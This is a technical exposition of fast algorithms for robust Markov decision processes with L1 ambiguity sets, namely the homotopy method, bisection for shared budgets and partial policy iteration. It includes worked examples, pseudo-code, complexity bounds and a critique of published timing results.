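If all the weights differ, then C = S and the bound becomes S² log S. Removing dominated receivers is then not guaranteed to save any work, and the method is not quasi-linear. For 1,000 successors, CS log₂(CS) is about 10,000 with one distinct weight, 130,000 with ten and 20 million with a thousand.

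The 2021 paper calls the method quasi-linear for weighted norms in its abstract and introduction without mentioning this condition, but its theorem includes C, and its discussion of the experiments limits the claim to uniform weights. The 2018 paper states in its conclusion that the worst case for weighted norms is quadratic. The slides for the conference talk by Ho and colleagues give the complexity as k·n log n, where n is the number of states times the number of actions and k can be as large as the number of states. In 2026, Ho and colleagues published an algorithm whose complexity for weighted norms, they say, is one order of magnitude lower than that of the 2018 method.

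C is only an upper limit on the number of receivers, which depends on how the weights are related to z. If the two are unrelated, the k-th successor in order of z has the lowest weight so far with probability 1/k. The expected number of receivers is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S, or about 7.5 for 1,000 successors, even if all the weights differ. In the worst case, the weights fall as z rises, and every successor is a possible receiver because it has a lower weight than all those that would do more damage.

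A planner can have good reasons to use such weights. In the 2021 experiments, each successor's weight is proportional to the distance between its value and the average, a choice meant to improve statistical guarantees. If z rises or falls steadily with the value, the weights shrink along the sorted list until the values reach the average, and every successor up to that point, which could be half of them, remains a possible receiver.

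### Timing single updates in 2018

For the conference paper, Ho and colleagues timed the minimisation for a single state and action on a desktop with an Intel i7-6700 processor, using Gurobi 7.5 for comparison. They varied the number of states from 50 to 400 and averaged the times over nine budgets between 0 and 2 and over five runs. In the random test problems, they drew the transition probabilities, values and weights independently, with weights between 0.5 and 2. The other problems came from a simple inventory model.

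The homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi with equal weights and about 100 times faster with unequal ones. Gurobi took about the same time in both cases, so unequal weights made the homotopy method roughly ten times slower. This fits the estimate for unrelated weights, which gives between six and seven possible receivers at 400 states instead of one.

In the inventory problems, weights slowed the method much less. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the random weights, which let the method eliminate fewer receivers. But the inventory weights may all have been equal. They describe these weights as 10/p̄ᵢ, limited to between 0.3 and 3. Since a probability is at most 1, 10/p̄ᵢ is at least 10, and every weight would be cut to 3. Unless the program differed from this description, the weighted inventory problems were equivalent to unweighted ones with a smaller budget,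 and only the random problems in the paper test unequal weights.

With separate budgets, the advantage over Gurobi did not grow noticeably with the number of states. The abstract of the 2018 paper says that the gap "grows considerably with problem size", but the measurements show this only when actions shared a budget.

The researchers also ran 100 full sweeps on three small control problems with equal weights. The times below are in milliseconds, and the ranges cover four budgets from 0.001 to 2:

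| Problem | States | Actions | Ordinary | Homotopy | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 702 | 2 | 5.64 | 27–43 | 18,692–23,277 |
| Inverted pendulum | 800 | 50 | 40.5 | 65–89 | 73,137–86,917 |
| Mountain car | 145 | 3 | 5.67 | 12–16 | 11,882–14,148 |

The robust sweeps took between 1.6 and 7.6 times as long as ordinary ones. With Gurobi, they took about 1,800 to 4,100 times as long. The budget made little difference to any of the times.

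### Timing 200 sweeps in 2021

The journal paper has larger tests, on the inventory and cart-pole problems that Gurobi solved slowly. In the inventory model, a retailer with room for I items can owe customers up to I/3 items and order up to I/2 at a time, so there are 4I/3 states and up to I/2 actions. Demand is normally distributed with mean I/2 and standard deviation I/5, rounded to whole items. With 500 states, the retailer has room for 375 items and can choose among nearly 190 order sizes.

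For the cart-pole problem, the researchers used the simulator from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The simulator's state consists of four continuous quantities, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers replaced this continuous state space with a finite sample of states, and estimated the transition probabilities from simulated moves that started near each sampled state.

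Each action has a budget of 0.1 in the cart-pole problem, half that in the inventory problem, and in both problems nature can use only successors that already have positive nominal probability. Ho and colleagues ran the same 200 sweeps with the homotopy method and with Gurobi 9.0 on an AMD Ryzen 9 3900X, a desktop processor with 12 cores. Fixing the number of sweeps separates the speed of the update from the number of updates a solution needs. The published times for separate budgets, in seconds, are:

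| Problem | States | Gurobi, equal weights | Homotopy, equal weights | Gurobi, unequal weights | Homotopy, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | 13.96 | 0.02 | 13.85 | 0.75 |
| Inventory | 500 | 583.20 | 0.36 | 440.35 | 20.69 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 20.00 | 4,071.47 | 109.27 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 9.50 | 0.18 | 12.70 | 1.93 |
| Cart-pole | 2,000 | 12.81 | 1.90 | 12.04 | 2.03 |
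| Cart-pole | 4,000 | 23.39 | 1.91 | 19.96 | 2.05 |

In the 500-state inventory problem, the homotopy method is about 1,600 times faster than Gurobi with equal weights and 21 times faster with unequal ones. Unequal weights make the homotopy method itself 57 times slower, a much larger slowdown than in 2018. The value-based weights probably leave many more possible receivers than random ones do.

Even so, the time per minimisation did not grow quadratically with the number of states. When the inventory problem grew from 100 to 1,000 states, the number of state-action pairs rose by a factor of 100 and the total time with unequal weights by a factor of 146, so the time per minimisation rose by only about half. Over the same range, the speedup over Gurobi increased from 18 to 37 times.

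The equal-weight times are harder to interpret. Between 500 and 1,000 states, the number of state-action pairs rises fourfold and the number of successors twofold, so the time should rise by a factor of eight or nine, but it rises by a factor of 56. Elsewhere in the paper, a complete run of value iteration on the same 1,000-state model takes 8.65 seconds, less than half the time reported here for 200 sweeps. At 500 states, the complete run takes longer than the 200 sweeps, as expected, by a factor of almost four. Something other than the algorithm probably affected at least one of these measurements, so the factor of 1,600 is best read as "about a thousand".

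The cart-pole times also look odd. The homotopy method takes about two seconds at both 2,000 and 4,000 states, regardless of the weights. A fixed overhead, such as setup time, would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the measured speedup over Gurobi, 6 to 12 times at these sizes, understates the speedup from the algorithm itself.

The time saved matters most for the 1,000-state inventory problem with unequal weights. Value iteration needs about 1,380 sweeps to reduce the error by a factor of a thousand. At the measured speeds, those sweeps would take nearly eight hours with Gurobi and about 13 minutes with the homotopy method.

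## Bisection when actions share one budget

With a separate budget for each action, the robust update takes one point of each response function, qₐ(κ), and keeps the largest. With a shared budget, nature also chooses how to divide κ among the actions, and the decision maker picks probabilities d that must hold up against every division. For one state, the update is

```
max over d   min over ξ   Σₐ dₐ qₐ(ξₐ)      subject to   Σₐ ξₐ ≤ κ,   ξ ≥ 0
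```

where ξₐ is the part of the budget that nature uses on action a. Ho and colleagues knew of no earlier special-purpose algorithm for this problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui had used bisection in 2005, but for separate budgets, a different kind of ambiguity set and a different search variable. The method that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2018 turns the choice of A probabilities and A budgets into a search for one number.

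### From a division of the budget to a single level

The first step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. The objective is linear in d and convex in ξ, and both range over convex, bounded sets, so the minimax theorem guarantees that the swap leaves the optimal value unchanged. Nature now divides the budget first, and the decision maker replies to a division that is already fixed. The best reply is simply the action with the highest remaining value, because no mixture can beat it. The problem becomes

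```
min over ξ   maxₐ qₐ(ξₐ)      subject to   Σₐ ξₐ ≤ κ,   ξ ≥ 0
```

Nature therefore wants to push the best remaining action as low as it can. Suppose it aims for a level u. It then has to bring every action down to u or below, and the least budget that does this for action a is the inverse of the response function:

```
qₐ⁻¹(u)  =  min ‖p − p̄ₐ‖   over distributions p with pᵀzₐ ≤ u
```

The inverse is zero if the action's nominal value is already at or below u, and infinite if nature cannot push the action that low with any budget. Nature can afford the level u if these budgets sum to at most κ, so the robust update equals

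```
the smallest u such that   Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(u) ≤ κ
```

If we plot the response functions of all the actions on the same axes and draw a horizontal line at height u, the line crosses each curve at the budget that action needs. Lowering the line moves every crossing to the right, so the total budget rises steadily as u falls. We want the height at which this total equals κ.

Suppose actions A and B share a budget of 0.9. Action A is the four-state example from the section on sorting, with z = (4, 3, 2, 1), p̄ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and equal weights. Action B has the same z and weights, but p̄ = (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The nominal value is 2.6 for A and 2.5 for B. B's response function falls by 1.5 per unit of budget until ξ = 1, when the successor with z = 1 has all the probability.

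The answer is u = 1.9. A budget of 0.4 lowers A to 2.0, and another 0.1 at the flatter slope of −1 lowers it to 1.9. B must fall by 0.6, which takes a budget of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. Together, A's 0.5 and B's 0.4 equal the shared budget of 0.9. The worst distributions are (0, 0.25, 0.4, 0.35) for A and (0.3, 0, 0, 0.7) for B, and both have an expected value of 1.9.

### The bisection loop

Because the total budget falls as u rises, we can find the right level by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it:

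```
1. lower ← a level that nature cannot afford
   upper ← a level that nature can afford
2. while upper − lower > 2ε:
       u ← (lower + upper)/2
       if Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(u) ≤ κ:   upper ← u
       else:                lower ← u
3. return (lower + upper)/2
```

The result is within ε of the true value. A safe choice for the upper end is the highest nominal value of any action, which takes no budget at all. For the lower end, we can use any level that is clearly too expensive. In the example, the level 1.0 would take a budget of 2.8, so we can start with the interval from 1.0 to 2.6:

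| Level u | Budget for A | Budget for B | Total | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 1.067 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.467 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The fourth pass happens to hit the answer, 1.9. But the test in the loop shows only that nature's budget is large enough to reach 1.9, so the program keeps raising the lower end until the interval is narrow enough. With ε set to one millionth, it takes 20 passes in all.

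The argument requires convex response functions but does not otherwise depend on the L1 norm. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2018 that the approach extends to other norms.

### Searching over breakpoints instead

For L1 sets, we can do without the tolerance. The homotopy method lists the breakpoints of each response function as pairs of a budget and a value. Reading each pair the other way round gives the breakpoints of the inverse, which is also piecewise linear. If we merge the breakpoint values of all the actions into one sorted list, the total budget is linear in u between any two neighbours on the list. It is then enough to find the two neighbours on either side of the answer and interpolate:

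```
1. compute the breakpoints of qₐ for every action a
2. f ← the largest, over all actions, of the lowest value qₐ can reach
   if Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(f) ≤ κ:   return f
3. merge all breakpoint values that are at least f into one sorted list
4. lower ← f;   upper ← the last entry of the list
5. while the list has entries between lower and upper:
       u ← the middle one of these entries
       if Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(u) ≤ κ:   upper ← u
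       else:                lower ← u
6. s ← Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(lower);   t ← Σₐ qₐ⁻¹(upper)
   return  upper − (upper − lower)(κ − t)/(s − t)
```

In the example, the list is 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.5, 2.6. The middle entry, 2.0, requires a budget of 0.733, which is within nature's budget of 0.9. The next entry tested, 1.4, requires 1.733, which exceeds it. The answer therefore lies between 1.4 and 2.0, and interpolation gives 2.0 − 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.733)/(1.733 − 0.733) = 1.9 after only two tests.

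Step 2 deals with large budgets. Some action always remains at f or above, however much of the budget nature uses, so u cannot be lower than f. The pseudo-code Ho and colleagues published in 2021 lacks this step. For a budget of 3 in the example, it would extrapolate past the end of the list and return 0.925, although no successor has a z below 1.

### What an update costs

Most of the work goes into the breakpoints. With C distinct weights, the homotopy method takes order CS log(CS) operations to find those of one action. Doing this for all A actions and merging the A sorted lists takes

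```
order  CSA log(CSA)
```

operations for one state. The search itself adds little. It makes about log(CSA) passes, and each pass looks up one value in each of A sorted lists, at a cost of log(CS) per list.

With equal weights, C = 1 and the running time is SA log(SA), compared with SA for an ordinary update. If all the weights differ, C = S and the running time rises to S²A log(SA). The method is therefore quasi-linear under the same condition as the homotopy method it relies on. Neither bound depends on a tolerance, which Ho and colleagues note is unusual for a bisection method.

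For a state with 500 successors and 190 actions, SA log₂(SA) is about 1.6 million, while the practical estimate for interior-point solvers, order (SA)³, is nearly 10¹⁵. Measured differences are far smaller than these figures suggest because commercial solvers exploit the many zeros in the constraints.

Storing the breakpoints can also take a lot of memory, since there are up to S² for each action, or S²A for each state. If most transitions are possible, the whole model has about that many transition probabilities. A program that handles one state at a time can reuse the space, so it needs at most a constant multiple of the memory that the model already takes up.

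### Recovering the randomised policy

The search returns u but not the probabilities d that guarantee it. In the swapped problem, a single action is the best reply once nature has divided its budget. In the original problem, the decision maker commits first. If the policy always plays A, nature spends the whole 0.9 on A, and the value falls to 1.5. Always playing B guarantees only 1.15. A policy that guarantees 1.9 has to mix the two actions.

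Ho and colleagues read the right mixture off the slopes. First compute ξₐ = qₐ⁻¹(u) for each action. An action whose nominal value is below u gets no budget from nature, and the policy never plays it. All the others end at exactly u. Let gₐ be the steepness of the response function at that point, that is, the loss of value per extra unit of budget. The policy plays each of these actions with a probability proportional to 1/gₐ:

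```
dₐ = (1/gₐ) / Σ_b (1/g_b)
```

In the example, A has steepness 1 and B has steepness 1.5. The reciprocals are 1 and 2/3, so the policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

This works because an extra unit of budget lowers the policy's expected value by the same amount, dₐgₐ, whichever action a in the mixture receives it (0.6 in the example). Suppose nature moves some budget from A to B. Because the response functions are convex, taking budget from A raises the expected value by at least this rate, and adding it to B lowers the expected value by at most this rate, so nature gains nothing. The policy therefore guarantees u. No other policy can guarantee more, because nature can always choose the division ξ, which holds every action at u or below. Thus d and ξ form a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

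Nature may still have several equally good ways to divide the budget. Against the 0.6/0.4 policy, it can put the whole budget on A, which again gives 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.9.

The value u falls continuously as the budget grows, but the probabilities change in jumps, because they depend only on slopes:

| Shared budget κ | Value u | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.067 | 2.6 to 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
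| 0.067 to 0.733 | 2.5 to 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.733 to 1.733 | 2.0 to 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.733 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At a budget where two rows meet, one of the response functions has a kink. Any slope between the slopes on either side of the kink gives an optimal policy, so at a budget of 0.733 the probability of A can be anything from 0.5 to 0.6.

The first jump in the optimal policy is the largest, going from never playing B to playing it half the time as the budget rises from 0.06 to 0.07. But the gain is tiny. At a budget of 0.07, the even mixture guarantees 2.4975, compared with 2.495 for always playing A. Where randomising is awkward, as in choosing a medical treatment, it makes sense to compare the two values before accepting the mixture.

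The formula divides by zero if an action ends at u with a slope of zero, which happens when nature has pushed the action to the lowest value it can reach. The policy then always plays that action, which guarantees u because further budget cannot lower the action's value. Nature may have budget left over that it cannot use.

If a third action C always leads to the successor with z = 2, and nature can only use successors with positive nominal probability, as in the 2021 experiments, then C is worth 2.0 whatever the budget. Bringing A and B down to 2.0 takes 0.733 of the 0.9 budget, and nature cannot push C any lower, so u = 2.0 and the policy always plays C. The 2021 pseudo-code fails here too. No budget can bring C down to 1.4, the next level on its list, so its interpolation formula would divide infinity by infinity.

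Recovering the policy takes O(A log S) operations because the breakpoints are already available. The homotopy method also gives the worst distribution for each action at its budget ξₐ.

### Measured times

In 2018, Ho and colleagues timed updates for a single state on random and inventory problems with 25 to 200 states and as many actions as states. They varied the budget from zero to 2A, which made little difference. Their program combined the two versions above by halving the interval until all the inverse functions were linear on it, then solving for u exactly. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Gurobi in most of the tests and about ten times slower than an ordinary update. Its advantage over Gurobi grew with the size of the problem. With 200 states and 200 actions, it was 1,500 times faster on the inventory problem and 49,000 times faster on the random one.

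Bisection's speed advantage over Gurobi is larger here than with separate budgets because Gurobi has to solve one large program per state instead of a small one for each action. For bisection, adding actions only adds more lists to merge.

The 2021 experiments, with the same 200 sweeps and the same machine as for the homotopy method, show smaller gains. The shared budget was 1.0 per state in the inventory problem and 0.1 in the cart-pole problem. Ho and colleagues report these times in seconds:

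| Problem | States | Gurobi, equal weights | Bisection, equal weights | Gurobi, unequal weights | Bisection, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | 24.67 | 0.06 | 21.36 | 0.86 |
| Inventory | 500 | 1,715.94 | 19.65 | 655.00 | 36.24 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 51.97 | 3,752.21 | 163.32 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 19.85 | 1.94 | 32.80 | 1.90 |
| Cart-pole | 2,000 | 13.33 | 1.88 | 13.08 | 1.95 |
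| Cart-pole | 4,000 | 23.29 | 1.76 | 21.16 | 2.14 |

In the inventory problem with 500 states and equal weights, bisection is 87 times faster than Gurobi. With 1,000 states and unequal weights, it is 23 times faster. In the cart-pole problem with 4,000 states and unequal weights, it is about ten times faster. But the bisection times for cart-pole are all close to two seconds, as are most of the homotopy times, probably because of the same fixed overhead.

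On the inventory problem with unequal weights, bisection with a shared budget took 15 per cent longer than the homotopy method with separate budgets for 100 states, 75 per cent longer for 500 and 49 per cent longer for 1,000. This fits the analysis above, in which the response functions account for most of the computation and the search adds little. At least with weighted norms, a modeller who prefers a shared budget because it is less conservative therefore has little reason to avoid it for being slower.

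The equal-weight times are less informative, as they were for the homotopy method. From 500 to 1,000 inventory states, the bisection time grows by a factor of only 2.6, instead of the expected eight or nine. With 500 states, bisection appears to be 55 times slower than the homotopy method, but that ratio depends on the doubtful time of 0.36 seconds from the previous section. With 100 and 1,000 states, bisection is about three times slower.

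### Evaluating a fixed policy

The robust policy update keeps the policy π fixed and asks only for its worst case:

```
min over ξ   Σₐ πₐ qₐ(ξₐ)      subject to   Σₐ ξₐ ≤ κ,   ξ ≥ 0
```

Bisection on u gives the wrong answer for a fixed policy π that randomises. The method relies on the decision maker's ability to switch to the best remaining action, which forces nature to bring all the actions down to one level. Against a fixed policy, nature should instead put the budget where the policy's probabilities make it most damaging. The problem is easier if π always plays one action, because nature then uses the whole budget on that action and the answer is qₐ(κ).

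In the example, bisection would divide the budget into 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Both actions are then worth 1.9, so every mixture of them appears to be worth 1.9. But if a policy plays A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, nature's best response is to use the entire budget on A, which lowers the policy's value to 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.6. The reported 1.9 overestimates the policy's worst-case value, so it is not a valid guarantee.

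Ho and colleagues therefore use a different search for this update. They replace the limit on the total budget with a price λ for each unit, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

```
max over λ ≥ 0   [  Σₐ  min over ξₐ ≥ 0  { πₐ qₐ(ξₐ) + λξₐ }   −   λκ  ]
```

Since the original problem is equivalent to a linear program, duality guarantees that this has the same optimal value. For a given λ, the actions no longer share a budget, so we can solve a small problem for each one separately. Nature keeps adding budget to action a as long as πₐ times the steepness of qₐ is greater than λ. The steepness only falls along the curve, so a binary search over the breakpoints finds the stopping point.

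The total budget that nature uses falls as the penalty λ per unit of budget rises. If the total exceeds κ, λ is too low, and if it is less than κ, λ is too high, so we can bisect on λ. The initial search interval can run from zero to the greatest initial steepness of any response function, since at that upper limit nature gains nothing by using any budget.

Suppose the policy plays A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. Multiplying each slope by the action's probability gives these rates of loss per unit of budget:

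| Action | Range of the action's budget | Steepness | Steepness × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.825 |
| A | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| A | 1.0 to 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B | 0 to 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.675 |

With a multiplier of 0.7 on the budget, nature would use only the first range, a total of 0.4. At 0.6, it would also use the whole range for B, bringing the total to 1.4. The available budget of 0.9 lies between these totals, so the correct multiplier is 0.675, at which nature is indifferent to how much it uses on B. It puts 0.4 on A and the remaining 0.5 on B. The policy's worst-case value is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × 1.75 = 1.8875, slightly below the optimal policy's 1.9.

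This search doesn't need a tolerance either, because the only candidates for λ are zero and the rates in the last column. We can also avoid searching for λ by sorting the ranges by their rates and allocating the budget from the top of the list down. Convexity ensures that the ranges of each action come up in the right order. Either way, the running time for one state is again at most of order CSA log(CSA), and computing the response functions takes most of that time.

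## Partial policy iteration: fewer updates

The homotopy and bisection methods make each robust update faster, but value iteration still needs many updates when the discount factor γ is near 1, because each sweep multiplies the error bound by γ. At γ = 0.999, cutting the bound by a factor of 1,000 takes about 6,900 sweeps.

Every sweep searches for the best action in every state, even after the choice of actions has stopped changing and only the values still have to converge. In the inventory model with 1,000 states and separate budgets, a sweep requires up to 375,000 minimisations, one for each state and order size. A sweep that only updates the values of a fixed, deterministic policy requires 1,000, one per state.

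Researchers have also sped up ordinary value iteration by combining several recent value functions, but Ho and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear how to extend these schemes to robust models. They instead built on policy iteration, which separates choosing actions from calculating values.

### Policy iteration with a worst case

Ordinary policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960, alternates between two steps. Evaluation computes the value function of the current policy, and improvement switches each state to the action that looks best under those values. Evaluation is easy because a fixed policy has a fixed matrix P of transition probabilities, so its values solve the S linear equations v = r + γPv. Solving these takes about S³ operations, and the solution accounts for all future rewards at once.

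In a robust model, the worst transition probabilities depend on the values, and the values depend on the probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. Iyengar's robust policy iteration of 2005 evaluates the policy exactly by solving a large linear program. For a deterministic policy and separate budgets, we can derive one from the dual program in the first section:

```
maximise     Σₛ v(s)
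subject to   v(s) ≤ yₛ + p̄ₛᵀhₛ − κₛλₛ                              for every state s
             yₛ + hₛᵢ ≤ rₛᵢ + γv(i),    −λₛwₛᵢ ≤ hₛᵢ ≤ λₛwₛᵢ       for every s and successor i
             λ ≥ 0
```

Quantities with the index s refer to the action that the policy takes in state s. The constraints keep v at or below the policy's worst-case values, and the maximisation raises it to them. The values v link all the states, so the program does not split into one small program per state. With 1,000 states and dense transitions, it has about a million variables, and policy iteration must solve a new program whenever the policy changes. Ho and colleagues say that in their experiments this method did not scale even to moderately sized problems, but neither of their running-time tables includes it.

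### Why careless shortcuts can cycle

Alternating between optimizing the policy and optimizing nature's probabilities can run forever. This method solves two ordinary problems in turn, finding the best policy for fixed probabilities and then the worst probabilities for that policy.

Consider the earlier three-state example with two actions, X and Y, in the start state. Action X has a nominal probability of 0.5 of reaching the good state and a budget of 0.4, so its worst case is 0.3. Action Y has a nominal probability of 0.45 and a budget of 0.1, so its worst case is 0.4, and Y is the robust choice. Suppose the program starts with X and leaves unused actions at their nominal probabilities, since changing them would not affect the current policy. Nature lowers the probability for X to 0.3, so the policy switches to Y, which is still at 0.45. Nature then lowers Y to 0.4 while X returns to 0.5,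 so the policy switches back to X.

Computing the worst case of the unused action as well would help with separate budgets, but even this fails with a shared budget. In the coin-tossing example from the first section, the action the policy does not play always looks better, so the program alternates between the two deterministic policies and never finds the even mixture.

Ho and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Condon on stochastic games, which showed that several natural variants of robust policy iteration loop for ever on some inputs. Some of these variants use the ordinary Bellman update in the improvement step. The full robust update avoids the loop in the first example because it compares the two worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and chooses Y. Errors in the evaluation step may also cause cycles, since the method alternates between maximising and minimising, and neither step starts from exact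 values.

### Robust modified policy iteration

Modified policy iteration is a popular compromise for ordinary models. It replaces the exact evaluation with a small number of sweeps that hold the policy fixed. Satia and Lave in 1973, and White and Eldeib in 1994, proposed robust versions, but Kaufman and Schaefer later questioned their convergence guarantees. In 2013, Kaufman and Schaefer published robust modified policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues believe was the first robust version with a valid convergence proof. Their algorithm improves the policy with the full robust Bellman update, then applies the robust policy update a fixed number of times.

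The proof starts from a value function that is at least as high as the optimal one everywhere and shows that the values decrease towards it. This argument assumes that the policy is evaluated by value iteration, so a user who substitutes a faster evaluation method loses the guarantee. The method also requires separate budgets, where a deterministic policy is optimal. Ho and colleagues set the number of evaluation sweeps to 1,000 in their experiments because its effect on the running time is not well understood. They add in their 2020 preprint that the method has no known convergence rate comparable to that of value iteration.

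### Partial policy iteration step by step

Partial policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues introduced in the 2020 preprint, works with both separate and shared budgets. It evaluates each policy only to within a tolerance ε, and the tolerance shrinks from one round to the next. Write L for the robust Bellman update, L_π for the robust policy update of policy π, and ‖x‖ for the largest absolute entry of x:

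```
1. v ← any value function;   k ← 1
2. improve:    compute Lv and a policy π that attains it
3. evaluate:   find a new v with  ‖L_π v − v‖ ≤ (1 − γ) εₖ
4. compute Lv
   if ‖Lv − v‖ + ‖L_π v − v‖ < (1 − γ) δ:   return π
5. choose εₖ₊₁ < γ εₖ;   k ← k + 1;   go to step 2
```

The program can reuse the update in step 4 for the next improvement, so the stopping test requires no extra robust Bellman update. An early policy is usually poor, and a rough evaluation is enough to improve it. Later improvements require more accurate values because the remaining differences between actions are small.

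For the evaluation in step 3, Ho and colleagues define an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states, in which nature is the decision maker. In each state, nature's action is a choice of transition probabilities from the ambiguity set, and its reward is the negative of the original reward. Nature's optimal value is therefore the negative of π's worst-case value. Nature has infinitely many actions in each state, but the robust policy update finds the best one, using the homotopy method for separate budgets and the search over the budget's Lagrange multiplier for shared budgets.

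This is an ordinary decision process, so any standard method can solve it, including ordinary policy iteration. This method starts with some transition probabilities in the ambiguity set, solves the linear equations for the values, lets nature choose new probabilities that are worst for those values, and repeats. The values fall in every round towards the worst case of π. They cannot cycle, because π stays fixed while nature optimises.

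In the example with actions X and Y and γ = 0.9, suppose the first policy plays X. Under the nominal probabilities, the start state is worth 2.37. Nature then lowers the probability of reaching the good state to 0.3, which reduces the value to 1.42, the lowest possible for this policy. With these values, the robust update gives 1.42 for X and 1.51 for Y, so the policy switches to Y. In the second evaluation, the start state's value falls from 2.13 under the nominal probabilities to 1.89 in the worst case. The next robust update gives 1.80 for X and 1.89 for Y, so the program stops with the right policy after two rounds, having solved four sets of linear equations. Value iteration from zero needs about 50 sweeps to bring every state's value within 0.01 of the optimum.

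The stopping test uses the error bound for value iteration twice. The current values v are within ‖Lv − v‖/(1 − γ) of the optimal robust values and within ‖L_π v − v‖/(1 − γ) of the worst-case values of π. If the sum of the bounds is below δ, the worst-case value of π is within δ of the optimum in every state.

The 2020 preprint used a simpler test, ‖Lv − v‖ < (1 − γ)δ/2. Its proof assumes that π is the greedy policy for the current v, but the algorithm chose π using the previous v. With a loose tolerance, v can be close to the optimum while π is considerably worse, and the algorithm would still return π under the old test. The journal version corrects the pseudo-code, but a later sentence still gives the old test, so a programmer should follow the pseudo-code.

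### What the theorem guarantees

Let gapₖ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the worst-case value of the k-th policy falls short of the optimum. If each tolerance is at most γᶜ times the previous one for some fixed c > 1, Ho and colleagues prove that

```
gapₖ₊₁  ≤  γᵏ ( gap₁ + 2ε₁ / ((1 − γᶜ⁻¹)(1 − γ)) )
```

The first of the proof's three steps bounds how much worse a new policy can be than the old one. The new policy is the best choice for the approximate values, which are within εₖ of the old policy's true worst-case values. This error can count against the new policy twice, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so following the new policy for one step loses at most 2γεₖ. If the loss repeats at every later step, the discounted total is at most 2γεₖ/(1 − γ). The policy can therefore get temporarily worse during a run.

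Next, the proof compares the new policy with the optimum. Apart from the evaluation error, the improvement step reduces the gap by a factor of γ, as a sweep of value iteration does, so

```
gapₖ₊₁  ≤  γ gapₖ + 2γεₖ / (1 − γ)
```

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives the theorem. Each later round multiplies the error from an earlier round by γ. If the tolerances fall faster than γ, the errors from all rounds add up to at most a constant times γᵏ. If they fell as fast as γ, the sum would have an extra factor of k. With a constant tolerance ε, the bound on the gap would approach 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is about 80,000ε at γ = 0.995.

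The guaranteed rate is no better than that of value iteration, even though a round of partial policy iteration takes much more computation than a sweep. The constant is also large, since the second term in the brackets is 80,000ε₁ when γ = 0.995 and c = 2. The theorem therefore proves that the method converges but does not explain why it is fast. Similarly, ordinary policy iteration has no known rate better than γ but usually needs far fewer rounds than its guarantee suggests.

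In their experiments, Ho and colleagues set the next tolerance to the smaller of γ²εₖ and half the bound on the current evaluation error. That bound is at most εₖ, so the tolerance at least halves in every round. At γ = 0.995, the theorem requires it to shrink by only just over half a per cent per round.

### Time to a complete solution

Ho and colleagues timed complete runs on the same computer and problems as for the single updates, again with γ = 0.995. All three methods used the homotopy or bisection method for their updates, so the differences come from the outer loop. The runs stopped at a precision of δ = 40 for the inventory problem and δ = 4 for cart-pole. With 1,000 inventory states, the retailer's margin of 0.6 per item and average demand of 375 items limit the discounted profit to about 45,000, so an error of 40 is around 0.1 per cent. With 100 states it is closer to 1 per cent.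 The times are in seconds, and "modified" stands for robust modified policy iteration, which does not handle shared budgets:

| Problem | States | Weights | Value iteration, separate | Modified, separate | Partial, separate | Value iteration, shared | Partial, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 500 | equal | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 24.69 | 2.71 |
| Inventory | 500 | unequal | 140.53 | 5.69 | 2.11 | 276.63 | 16.76 |
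| Inventory | 1,000 | equal | 8.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 217.90 | 13.98 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | unequal | 393.90 | 14.36 | 6.90 | 519.21 | 163.18 |
| Cart-pole | 20,000 | equal | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 16.24 | 2.40 |
| Cart-pole | 20,000 | unequal | 6.37 | 3.22 | 0.62 | 28.50 | 9.30 |

For the 1,000-state inventory problem with separate budgets and unequal weights, partial policy iteration is 57 times faster than value iteration and about twice as fast as the modified method. The largest speedup over value iteration in Ho and colleagues' results is 73 times, for the 100-state inventory problem, though they describe the advantage as almost up to 100 times.

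With equal weights, the older modified method is more than twice as fast as partial policy iteration at 500 and 1,000 states. This is probably because partial policy iteration evaluates a policy here by solving a system of S linear equations several times, and each solve takes S³ operations whether or not the weights are equal. With equal weights, each minimisation is so quick that 1,000 plain sweeps take less time than solving the equations. Unequal weights slow the sweeps so much that partial policy iteration becomes faster. A program could choose among evaluation methods to suit the problem, because the theorem allows any of them.

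For cart-pole, the researchers used ordinary modified policy iteration on nature's problem, because a full matrix for 20,000 states would fill 3.2 gigabytes and solving the equations would take trillions of operations. The gain over value iteration with separate budgets is small when the weights are equal. With only two actions, a sweep for a fixed policy saves just half of the minimisations.

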